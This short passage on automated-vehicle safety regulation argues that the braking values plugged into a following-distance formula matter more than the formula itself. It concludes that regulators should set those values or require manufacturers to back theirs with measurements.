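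The braking values used in the formula can matter more than the formula itself. If a manufacturer assumes that both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared, the gap for a 0.1-second response shrinks from 28.5 metres to 3. A law that adopted the formula but let manufacturers choose the values would therefore require very little. The regulator would have to set the braking values itself or demand that manufacturers support theirs with measurements.
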